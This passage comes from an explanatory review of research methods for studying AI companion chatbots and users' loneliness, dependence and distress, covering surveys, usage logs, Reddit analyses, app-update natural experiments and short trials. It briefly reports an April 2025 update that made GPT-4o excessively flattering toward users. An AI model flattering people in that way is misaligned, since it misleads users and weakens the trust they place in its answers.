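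These are very small numbers. On the 1-to-4 loneliness scale used by Fang and colleagues, where the SD was 0.77, a difference of 0.03 SD would be about 0.02 points. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots at follow-up, the three significant indirect links were somewhat larger, at −0.03 to −0.06. (The lack of a clear direct link also doesn't mean that early use was unrelated to later well-being, because c compares people with the same later use. Adding the direct and indirect links for intensity gives about −0.06.)

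Step b is the weak one because the researchers measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so the data don't show which came first. Suppose Ruth loses her job in November, feels miserable and starts talking to the app every night. In the December follow-up survey, she reports heavy use and low well-being, and in the model this counts as harm that passed through sustained use. Step a doesn't solve this problem, since it shows only that heavy users tend to remain heavy users.

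The researchers tried to address the timing by simulating use at a point between the two surveys, as a weighted average of the two real measurements plus random noise. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to use at baseline. The simulated values add no new information about the months in between. The weakening is also what one would expect if low well-being and heavy use mostly occur at the same time.

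The model also lacks half of the cross-lagged design, because earlier well-being enters the equations for later use only through the correction for dropouts described below. The published analysis therefore can't show whether users became unhappy after confiding in their chatbots or confided because they were already unhappy. With only two waves, the model couldn't include a random intercept either.

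The panel shows more clearly how use develops. People who used the chatbots more intensively at baseline were more likely to still be using them a year later, and they later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. Of the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. This is some evidence that people can come to use chatbots for companionship without having looked for it.

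The evidence for the second account, in which chatbots displace people, is weaker still. Zhang's team asked about time spent with others in person only at follow-up, in a single question about the past week. More intensive users reported less in-person time (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who reported less had lower well-being. But we can't tell whether these users' in-person time had fallen, because we don't know how much they had a year earlier. Trials, discussed later, can test displacement more directly.

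The coefficients suggest that lower in-person interaction explained less of the links between chatbot use and well-being than the abstract's phrase "mainly explained" implies. When the researchers added in-person time to the model, the link between follow-up intensity and well-being shrank from −0.08 to −0.06. It was no longer statistically significant, but about three-quarters of it remained.

### Early signs of problematic use

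Suh and colleagues used a similar method to look for warning signs of problematic use. In August 2024, at the end of the five-week trial described earlier, 149 people reported why they used AI: to escape problems, for social reasons, for entertainment, or to get things done. A year later, 114 of them answered ten questions about problematic use, such as whether they lost sleep over it or hid it from their family.

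All four motives predicted problematic use. People who had reported any social motivation scored about half a point higher on the 1-to-5 scale than those who had reported none, and the difference for escape was almost the same. Even wanting to get things done predicted slightly more problematic use. The researchers couldn't reliably distinguish between the four motives, so they found only that keen users of any kind were more likely to report problems later.

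They then tested what might explain this link and found that what people used AI for mattered more than how often they used it. The indirect link from overall motivation was 0.32 through emotional use, meaning using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and 0.10 through frequency of use. If this is right, a company that tracks only how often people log in could miss many of the people it should worry about.

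However, the researchers measured emotional use, frequency of use and problematic use in the same survey, so they say their models can't show which came first. One of the ten questions about problematic use also asks about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is nearly the same as emotional use. The link remained when they dropped that question, which suggests that the overlapping wording doesn't explain it, but this check doesn't resolve the timing. They interpret their findings as a sign that a "drift" towards emotional use may be risky, but acknowledge that they measured emotional use only once and so couldn't observe it changing.

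The study also measured problematic use only at the end. Some participants may already have been struggling in August 2024, in which case their motives were a symptom of the problem rather than an early warning. Motivation was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.75 between 2024 and 2025. But overall motivation in 2024, together with age, education and mental health, accounted for about 39% of the variation in problematic use, compared with about 64% for motivation reported in the follow-up survey. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the problematic use scale, so there were few serious cases to predict.

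### People who don't come back

Panels lose more people the longer they run. In Folk and Dunn's study, 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Suh and colleagues kept 76.5% of their participants, but 74% of those who left had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. *Living with AI Companions* lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had stopped using Prolific, the recruitment site.

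When people drop out of a survey, the average can change even if no one's answers do. In the Character.AI panel, average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 at baseline and 4.41 at follow-up, but the first average covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned. People with higher well-being were less likely to return, as were the most intensive users.

The models adjust for baseline well-being and the baseline level of the kind of use being studied, but they can't directly adjust for what happened to people afterwards. If many of the missing users kept chatting for hours a day and felt fine, the users who remained would make the app look worse than it is.

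To deal with this, the researchers used a two-step Heckman correction. They first used each person's baseline answers and number of past Prolific tasks that clients had approved to estimate that person's chance of returning. From this they calculated a correction term, which is largest for people who returned despite a low estimated chance. These people presumably had some unmeasured reason to come back. If that reason also affects well-being, including the term in the well-being equation should correct the bias.

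This correction works only under strong assumptions. The unmeasured influences on returning and on well-being must follow a particular joint distribution, usually a two-dimensional bell curve. The correction is also most credible when a variable affects whether people return but has no separate connection with well-being. Here, that variable has to be past Prolific approvals, which is questionable because someone who has completed thousands of paid online tasks may be short of money or spend most of the day at home.

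The correction term had a coefficient of 0.18 in the equation for in-person time, which is somewhat concerning. It means that people with a higher predicted chance of dropping out reported more time with others. This could be the dropout bias that the term is meant to correct for, but it could also mean that people who do a lot of online tasks see fewer people, which would violate the assumption. The term was close to zero in the well-being equations, which is mildly reassuring if one accepts the assumptions.

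### What happens between the waves

Even a panel with many waves, no dropouts and a random intercept can't remove the effects of events that change both app use and mood. Suppose Ruth's boyfriend leaves her in June. She starts talking to the app in the evenings that month, and she grows lonelier through the summer as their mutual friends drift away. In the data, Ruth uses the app more than usual and is then lonelier than usual, as if the app had harmed her. The random intercept adjusts only for lasting differences between people, so it doesn't account for the break-up. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that models with random intercepts can't account for confounders that vary over time, so they remain open to the same kind of spurious findings as the basic model.

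Folk and Dunn partly addressed this by asking about major life events, including moves, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people who had a break-up tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more, and major life events in general did not predict an increase in use. This makes break-ups a less likely explanation for the results on average, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes that people may not think of as events, such as growing apart from a friend or months of poor sleep.

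When surveys are a year or more apart, a lot can change between them. In the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, 25 of the 114 participants reported a mental health condition that they had not reported 14 months earlier, while only two no longer reported one. Average dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20 over the same period, but the chatbots changed too, and the researchers can't separate the effects of changes in the products from changes in the people. More frequent surveys would show the order of events more precisely, but they would not solve the problem of Ruth's break-up, because it came before both the chatting and the loneliness.

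## Usage logs, public posts and natural experiments

Most of the surveys described so far ask people to estimate how much they use chatbots, and people do this badly. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, found that self-reported use correlated at only 0.38 with logged use, and that questionnaires about problematic use matched the logs even less well. Random errors make real links look weaker, but if unhappy people overestimate their use more than others do, a survey can show a link between use and unhappiness that doesn't exist.

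A usage log, the platform's own record of messages, sessions and time, largely avoids this problem. It also contains what people wrote, so researchers can look for emotional use without asking anyone about it. But there are far too many conversations to read, and most users wouldn't want strangers reading them.

### How a log study works

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations.

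The researchers sampled the conversations of two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. They chose this feature because they expected it to attract more emotional use. One group, the "power users", contained everyone who had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day of the study. The other was a random sample of the feature's users.

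They then labelled the conversations with classifiers. Each classifier was a language model that received a conversation and a question, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support, and answered yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. The system ran each of 20 narrower classifiers only if a relevant broad one answered yes. This saved a lot of computation, but the system could not recover anything the broad classifiers had missed. Six of the narrower classifiers checked only the chatbot's messages, for instance for whether it called the user "honey". A high score on these may reflect how the company built the chatbot more than how the user feels.

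To protect privacy, the team stored only the labels, and nobody read the conversations. They tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples instead, so we don't know how often the labels were wrong in the study itself. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) read 100 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as sad and found explicit sadness in only 65.

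Finally, researchers have to decide whether to count users or messages. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 users send 20 messages a week, none of them emotional, and the other ten send 500 each, half of them emotional. Emotional use then involves 1% of users but about 10% of messages. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of how common emotional use is.

Long conversations are also more likely to be wrongly counted as emotional, because Phang and colleagues usually counted a conversation as emotional if any one message triggered the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of one another, then among conversations in which nothing emotional happened, it will flag 18% of those with 20 messages and 63% of those with 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't.

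The team checked this by calculating how likely a fixed number of randomly chosen messages would be to include a flagged one. If m of a conversation's N messages are flagged and the researchers draw K of them, then

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K = 10, one flagged message gives a ten-message conversation a score of 1 and a 40-message conversation a score of 0.25. When they applied this to data from the accompanying trial, the heaviest users scored relatively lower than before, but the overall pattern remained.

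### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Even an accurate classifier can be nearly useless for counting something rare. Suppose 0.15% of a million users show signs of emotional reliance, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 11,300 users, when only 1,500 show those signs.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Show signs of reliance | 1,500 | 1,350 |
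| Do not | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

A company that simply counted the flags would report that 1.1% of its users were emotionally reliant, more than seven times the true share. About 88% of the users it flagged would not be emotionally reliant.

If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

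This gives the correct figure, 0.15%. But if the false-positive rate is really 1.1% and the researchers believe it is 1.0%, their corrected estimate would be 0.26%. If it is really 0.9%, they would get 0.04%. People would have to check nearly 40,000 conversations by hand to measure the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Flags may still help researchers choose which conversations to review, since reliant users are about 80 times as common in the flagged group as they are overall.

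The 0.15% comes from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), in which OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably, as the example above shows. Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 400 million in early 2025, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000 people.

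A few months earlier, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reported that 2.9% of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, were emotional, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. The 2.9% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Anthropic counted conversations, including those with people who wanted advice about a career or a relationship, while OpenAI counted only people with signs of unusual attachment. To find out whether Claude or ChatGPT has more emotionally reliant users, both companies would have to run the same classifier on samples drawn in the same way, and publish its error rates on each product.

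### A small group with most of the emotional use

Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, and found that most of them triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Because the power users were already some of the heaviest voice users on the platform, their top tenth is a tiny and unusual part of ChatGPT's users, and an average across the platform would barely reflect them.

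The researchers also invited both groups to take a short survey and linked the answers to each person's account. They received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. Among roughly 400 respondents whose conversations the team could classify, those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more affection and sought more support in their chats, which gives some reason to trust the classifiers. However, people chose whether to respond, and the survey appeared only on the website, whereas voice mode had launched on phones.

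Log studies can follow the same people without asking them to come back, which avoids much of the dropout that troubles panel surveys. For each power user with at least 14 days of use, the team fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most users' lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. This is mildly reassuring, but people entered the study only after an exceptionally heavy day. If a user had grown steadily more attached over the six months before that day, the team would have missed the increase and might have recorded only what came after the peak.

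A comparison of voice and text shows how easily usage logs can mislead about cause. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. A 981-person trial run alongside, which assigned voice at random, found no clear difference of this kind, so the gap in the logs is weak evidence that a human-sounding voice draws people into emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversation choose voice.

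Much of what matters happens outside the app, so usage logs don't record it. If a user goes from ten messages a day to 80 in June after a break-up, OpenAI can see the increase but not the break-up, unless she mentions it. If she then stops writing in August, the log will be the same whether she has made friends, moved to a competitor's app or become too depressed to type.

### What Reddit users wrote before and after

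Researchers without access to a platform's logs can use public posts, where people also write about other parts of their lives. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a study led from Aalto University in Finland, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Reddit posts to estimate how Replika affects its users.

Researchers searched the largest Replika forum for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and found 3,451. They collected everything each person posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum. They did the same for people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about films and cute animals.

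The team used propensity score matching to make the groups comparable. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone with a given history belongs to the Replika group. The researchers calculated it from how much people posted, which words they used and how often their posts contained signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. Matching people with similar scores left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups of 5,657 to 6,770 people. The largest remaining difference in any characteristic was 0.23 standard deviations, which was within the team's limit of 0.25 but above the 0.1 that many researchers prefer.

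Matching handles only differences that researchers can measure. The team therefore also used difference-in-differences, which compares changes:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

If Replika users have always been half a point lonelier for reasons nobody recorded, the subtraction removes that half point, along with anything that affected both groups equally, such as a bad winter. The key assumption, parallel trends, is that without Replika both groups would have changed by the same amount. Yuan and colleagues report checking this assumption, but researchers can only check whether the groups moved together beforehand, not whether they would have continued to.

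The share of Replika users' posts that sounded lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points relative to the comparison groups, and the share with signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. The paper also reports the loneliness gap as a relative difference of 63% to 106%, which sounds much larger. Replika users also wrote more about other people and relationships.

There is good reason to doubt that Replika caused the worrying increase in lonely posts. In the results table, the mean change in loneliness is 0.03 for Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the comparison groups, so most of the gap arose because those groups started to sound less lonely.

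Matching on past loneliness can produce this pattern because people drift back towards their usual level, as they do in panel surveys. Suppose 5% of the posts by Ruth, a Replika user, usually sound lonely. The researchers match her with Ben, a non-user whose usual figure is 2% but who reached 5% in a bad year. A year later, Ruth is still at 5% and Ben is back at 2%. The calculation gives (5 − 5) − (2 − 5) = 3 percentage points, even though Replika had no effect. This drift could explain some of the difference in suicidal expression, but not all of it, because Replika users' own figure rose by 0.12 while the comparison groups' fell by 0.10 to 0.19.

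The starting date is also a problem, because a person's first post in a Replika forum isn't their first conversation with Replika. Ruth might use the app happily for a year and join the forum only when something goes wrong, or she might download it and join on the same day because her boyfriend has just left. In either case, the "after" year begins at a bad moment. The paper also doesn't describe removing the Replika forum posts from people's timelines, so someone could raise their own loneliness score just by writing there about why they wanted a companion.

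In *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a statement from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, study co-author Talayeh Aledavood says that "over time, people stop reaching out". The Reddit data provide only weak support for this. Replika users replied to others less than people in the chatbot and voice assistant forums did, but not less than general Reddit users. The better evidence comes from the team's 18 interviews, in which one participant said Replika was enough and there was no real need for friends. According to the statement, the findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad.

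### When an app changes overnight

Difference-in-differences is more convincing when the people studied did not choose when the change happened. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to minors. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before replied "let's change the subject". The company restored the feature for existing users on 24 March.

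The update was a natural experiment because its timing had nothing to do with how any individual user felt. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the update, the daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. Over the same weeks in 2022 it had fallen by one point, so the season doesn't explain the increase. The share also didn't rise after a different Replika update in June 2023. Posts that mentioned mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts.

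In a 2026 follow-up, De Freitas's team also studied OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, which many users experienced as a change to a colder personality. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the team analysed 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. The 25-point Replika increase is more than twice the 11 points in the earlier paper on the same event. Differences in sampling, labelling or averaging presumably explain this, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

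A bigger difficulty is that different people may have been posting. The Replika forums went from 93 posts a day to 374, and some of the increase came from people who had a complaint and had not posted before. Their posts can make the average post much sadder without the average user becoming sadder by the same amount. Following the same accounts before and after would help, but it would still miss everyone who never posts.

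In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for a general pattern in 30 disruptions they compiled from 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven were withdrawals of a service, character or model, including the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate. Seven limited how much people could chat or how long their history lasted, as when Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. Only four changed the underlying model while leaving the companion in place, such as the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI reversed within days. The companies most often acted for safety or regulatory reasons.

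For the 19 disruptions with a clear date and enough posts, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and measures how far later posts depart from it. For one event, leaving out the details of how the model pools information across events, it is

expected distress on day t = a + b × t + control forums + D × (jump + change in slope × t)

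where D is 0 before the disruption and 1 from that day on. The control forums, about films, mental health and Alexa, capture anything that affected Reddit more widely.

On average, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10%, of stress by 6% and of suicidal thoughts by 12%. If 2% of posts had shown signs of suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would afterward. The 95% interval for suicidal expression includes a small decrease, but the researchers still counted the change as an increase under their method for limiting errors about the direction of effects. Signs of stress declined slightly over the following days.

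The jump in suicidal expression was larger when a disruption removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a model or a kind of intimacy. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations. These comparisons are tentative because they divide only 19 events in several ways.

Do and colleagues also generally required evidence that users had reacted badly before including a disruption, unless users had lost access altogether. They note that this may favour controversial events. The 10% figure is therefore not the effect of a typical update, because they left out updates that nobody minded.

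### Grief, dependence or anger?

The despair on these forums doesn't prove that people had become dependent. People can grieve for a dog without having depended on it to cope, and they get angry when a company takes away something they paid for.

There was a lot of anger after the Replika update. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that mentioned mental health problems. Sadness was the most common emotion, at about 43 posts a day, but the difference from anger, at about 30, wasn't statistically significant. De Freitas and colleagues checked 100 "sad" posts, and 40 of them linked the sadness to a complete loss of the companion. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, a researcher named Rocha says that users resented and mourned the update because it felt like a change in personality.

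Anger at the company doesn't seem to explain the grief, though. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. About 27% of the 1,482 posts showed emotional attachment. Posts that complained more about being forced to switch also demanded more rights, but didn't express more grief. If the grief were just a complaint about the company, it should have risen with the complaints about being forced to switch.

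A survey of 120 Replika users also suggests that they distinguish losing a relationship from losing a product. De Freitas and colleagues asked them to imagine losing Replika, their favourite app, their car, a pet and several other things. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as Replika, but to mourn Replika more than anything except the pet. However, people can be bad at predicting their feelings, and the sample probably contained many devoted users because the company's chief executive had helped to recruit it.

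Users' reactions to the Soulmate shutdown are also more consistent with attachment than with annoyance. In a study by Banks that Do and colleagues summarise, many of the 58 users described the shutdown as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

None of this establishes dependence. Someone could post sadly about their Replika for a month while still going to work and seeing friends. Researchers would have to know whether distress lasted, whether sleep or work suffered, and whether those who had relied most on the companion beforehand fared worst. Fourteen days of forum posts can't show this. Two equally dependent people could also react quite differently to the same update. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that users' reactions were shaped by whom they held responsible, whether the loss seemed final and how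 human they thought their companion was.

These events show the effect of losing a companion, or of having it change, on people who already had one. The distress doesn't establish that the companions had been harmful. If Ruth's app had been her best source of comfort, losing it would hurt because it had been doing her good. Researchers who want to know whether she would be better off without it need a planned withdrawal and a comparison group.

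### Tests that only companies can run

An A/B test is a randomized trial in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of its product and compares what they do. It could test whether a warmer tone, a longer memory or a reminder to take a break changes how often people return late at night, or how many conversations show signs of reliance. Because people use the app for their own reasons and may not know a test is under way, such tests have high ecological validity and little risk of demand effects.

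They can also detect changes in rare behaviour. Suppose a new design reduces the share of reliant users from 0.15% to 0.12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level, a company would need about 235,000 people in each group, even with a perfect classifier. With the imperfect classifier in the table above, it would need about 2.4 million. An academic trial with 1,000 participants would contain one or two reliant users.

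But an A/B test that records only behaviour in the app, like any other usage log, doesn't show why that behaviour changed or what people do outside the app. If people chat 10% less with version B, the company can't tell whether they are spending more time with friends or find version B boring. It would have to survey a random sample of each group and account for possible differences between the people who answer in each.

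Phang and colleagues argue that companies should tell users about experiments on emotional well-being and let them opt in, especially when the aim is to study harm. This is reasonable, but opting in brings back some self-selection. When a company plans to change its product anyway, it could release the update to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else. That would turn many of the disruptions described above into randomized experiments. Companies already experiment with features that matter to attached users. Chai, for example, tested a limit that hid chats more than 14 days old, and users objected that they could no longer return to old conversations.

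Outsiders can't run these tests without a company's cooperation, and companies that cooperate don't always share their logs. In the ChatGPT study, the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions and helped design the trial, but OpenAI staff did the platform analysis. OpenAI published the prompts for its classifiers, so other researchers can run them on conversations that users donate, but they can't check how accurate the labels were on the original 3 million conversations.

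To check a company's A/B test, an outside team would need the plan written before the test began, the number of people assigned to each version and the number who left. The team would also need results for the heaviest users and the classifier's error rates for each version. If version B changes how the chatbot talks, the classifier may make different mistakes on it, and the company could report a change in its users that is really a change in the labels. Approved researchers could check for this in a secure facility where they analyse the data without taking it away. They would also need a register of every test the company ran on emotional use, including unpublished ones, because a company that runs 20 tests of a feature and releases only the most favourable result could make a harmful feature look safe.

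## Short experiments on comfort, closeness and attachment

Researchers who can't run tests on a company's users can build their own chatbot and pay people to talk to it. In most experiments on comfort and closeness, researchers recruit a few hundred adults through a site such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk and ask them how they feel. They then randomly assign each person to talk to an AI companion or do something else for five to fifteen minutes, and ask everyone the same questions again.

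Short experiments use random assignment to avoid the self-selection that makes surveys and usage logs hard to interpret, and researchers can finish them within days. But they cover only people's first minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, and many participants can tell what the researchers hope to find.

### Fifteen minutes of company

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran four experiments of this kind. In the one with the most comparisons, four groups spent 15 minutes either talking to a chatbot built on GPT-3, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group talked to the chatbot but believed it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

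| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did and clearly more than doing nothing, although 4.9 points of the 11.7-point difference from doing nothing came from people getting lonelier while sitting alone. The evidence that the companion worked better than YouTube is weaker. Loneliness fell only 3.7 points more after the companion than after YouTube, and the published test statistics imply a standard error of about 2.4 for that difference, so it could easily be chance.

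The result for people who took the chatbot for a person is even less reliable. The software moved participants into this group if it couldn't find them a human partner within a minute, and the researchers then dropped the 63% who saw through the deception. The 32 who remained were unusually trusting, and they started out lonelier than the people who knew they were talking to an AI. Their large improvement is therefore weak evidence that believing one's partner is human helps.

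De Freitas and colleagues tested why the chats helped by randomly assigning 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant that showed no emotion. It didn't fall with a chatbot that could handle only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants also rated how heard they felt, for instance whether the chatbot "put itself in my shoes". Ratings averaged 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot.

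In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of Jessie's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomize how heard people felt. Participants rated it within minutes of rating their loneliness, so a good mood may have led some to report both feeling more heard and feeling less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, adds a check which suggests that talking about oneself and being distracted don't explain the effect on their own.

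According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk by De Freitas, the loneliest people benefited most. But their loneliness would probably have returned towards its usual level anyway, and people who score near zero have little room to improve. Researchers can only establish an extra benefit by comparing the loneliest chatbot users with equally lonely people who didn't chat.

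### A week of chats, and a control group that also improved

In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues asked one group to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and another group only to rate their loneliness once a day. Among the 314 people who completed the week of chats, the average loneliness rating was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each later day.

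Loneliness also fell among the 362 people in the control group, by about 1.4 points a day. Over the week that comes to roughly 8.5 points, more than the 5.9-point drop after a typical chat. Without a control group, researchers would have credited the chatbot with a decline that happened without it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring and supportive. Alternatively, people may give milder answers once a questionnaire becomes routine, in which case their loneliness may not have changed.

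On most days, people who had just chatted were less lonely than the control group, but the relief showed little sign of lasting until the next day. Chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before their chats, which was no better than the control group's averages of 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. The preprint's abstract described a consistent reduction "over the course of a week", while the journal version more accurately describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

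More people also dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, against 14% of the control group), probably because its sessions took 20 minutes and the control group's took just over one. The results held up when the researchers matched the groups on demographics and when they included the dropouts, but matching can't correct for people quitting because they disliked the chatbot.

### When participants can guess the answer

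Participants who are asked about loneliness just before and just after a friendly chat can tell what the study is about. The purpose was even more obvious in the five-group experiment, because participants first had to predict whether the activity would make them feel more or less lonely.

In the week-long study, a separate group of 246 people only imagined chatting with the companion each day. They predicted that a chat would lower their loneliness by 4.4 points on average, and people who actually chatted reported a drop of 5.9. The first group may have predicted well, but participants who felt no different after chatting could also have produced three-quarters of that drop by reporting what they had expected to feel.

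Random assignment removes such demand effects only if they are equally large in both groups, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) explain in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. They probably aren't equal here, because someone who has just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot that converts units has little reason to think she is expected to feel less lonely.

One remedy is to ask about loneliness only afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues did this with 713 people, whose loneliness scores averaged 25.6 after talking to the companion and 36.9 after talking to the limited chatbot (d = 0.40). This 11.3-point gap is slightly larger than the 9.6-point gap between the same chatbots in the earlier experiment, so the question beforehand didn't create the effect. But participants could still guess the purpose when a question about loneliness followed a chat with a caring companion. Researchers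 who skip the first measurement also need more participants, because they can't subtract each person's starting point.

Cover stories hide a study's purpose, but they can fail, as the deception about human partners did for most participants. Even when participants believe the story, they may act on some other guess about what the researchers want, and that guess may differ between groups.

Researchers can also record what people do, such as how long they keep chatting once they are free to leave, or how they react to companion apps' farewell messages. Acting means giving up something, such as time or money, so behaviour seems harder to fake than a rating. But participants may still act as they think the researchers expect. De Quidt and colleagues found that people responded to hints about the hypothesis roughly as strongly when real money was at stake as when their choices were hypothetical.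 Behaviour may also reflect something other than what researchers intend to measure, since a person can chat for an hour without becoming any less lonely.

### Putting a limit on the bias

De Quidt and colleagues propose announcing a hypothesis instead of hiding it. In their experiments, the researchers told some participants that they were expected to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they were expected to do less. If this open announcement changes people's behavior more than any clue in the original study did, then the result without demand effects lies between the results of the two groups.

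To apply this to a chatbot, researchers would make both announcements to both groups and then combine the results in the least and most favourable ways:

smallest effect = comparison group told to expect less loneliness − chatbot group told to expect more

largest effect = comparison group told to expect more loneliness − chatbot group told to expect less

Here is an invented example, with numbers close to those from the experiment that measured loneliness only afterwards.

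| What the researchers say they expect | Loneliness after companion | Loneliness after limited chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 24 | 35 |
| Nothing | 26 | 37 |
| More loneliness | 28 | 39 |

Without an announcement, the companion lowers loneliness by 11 points. The smallest effect is 35 − 28 = 7 points and the largest is 39 − 24 = 15. Even the smallest is above zero, so demand effects of this size can't explain the whole benefit.

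In this example, the announcements produce a four-point range in each group, or about 0.14 SD. This is close to the average of 0.13 SD that de Quidt and colleagues found in 11 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or pressing keys for pay. When they used stronger wording, telling people "You will do us a favor" by choosing more or less, the average rose to about 0.6 SD. On the loneliness scale, that would be about 17 points. The limits on the companion's effect would then run from −6 to 28, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

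The wider limits are probably too pessimistic, since De Freitas and colleagues didn't ask anyone for a favour. But people may find it easier to adjust a rating of their feelings than to press keys faster. The method also works only if few participants deliberately do the opposite of what researchers want, and about 5% did so in a test of the stronger wording.

Other evidence on the size of demand effects is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 52 studies and found that telling people the hypothesis shifted their responses towards it by 0.21 SD on average, with large differences between studies. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) found no shift among 2,254 Prolific participants, even though they understood the hypothesis. Demand effects therefore probably don't explain all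 of the 0.40 SD gap between the companion and the limited chatbot. They could explain a much larger share of the week-long result, where the gap between chatbot users and the control group was 0.11 to 0.14 SD on the days it was smallest.

### What a label changes

People's expectations also depend on who they think they are talking to. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, separated the effect of a partner's words from the effect of how the partner was labelled. For about 15 minutes, 492 students in Germany each exchanged answers with a partner to questions designed to make strangers feel close quickly.

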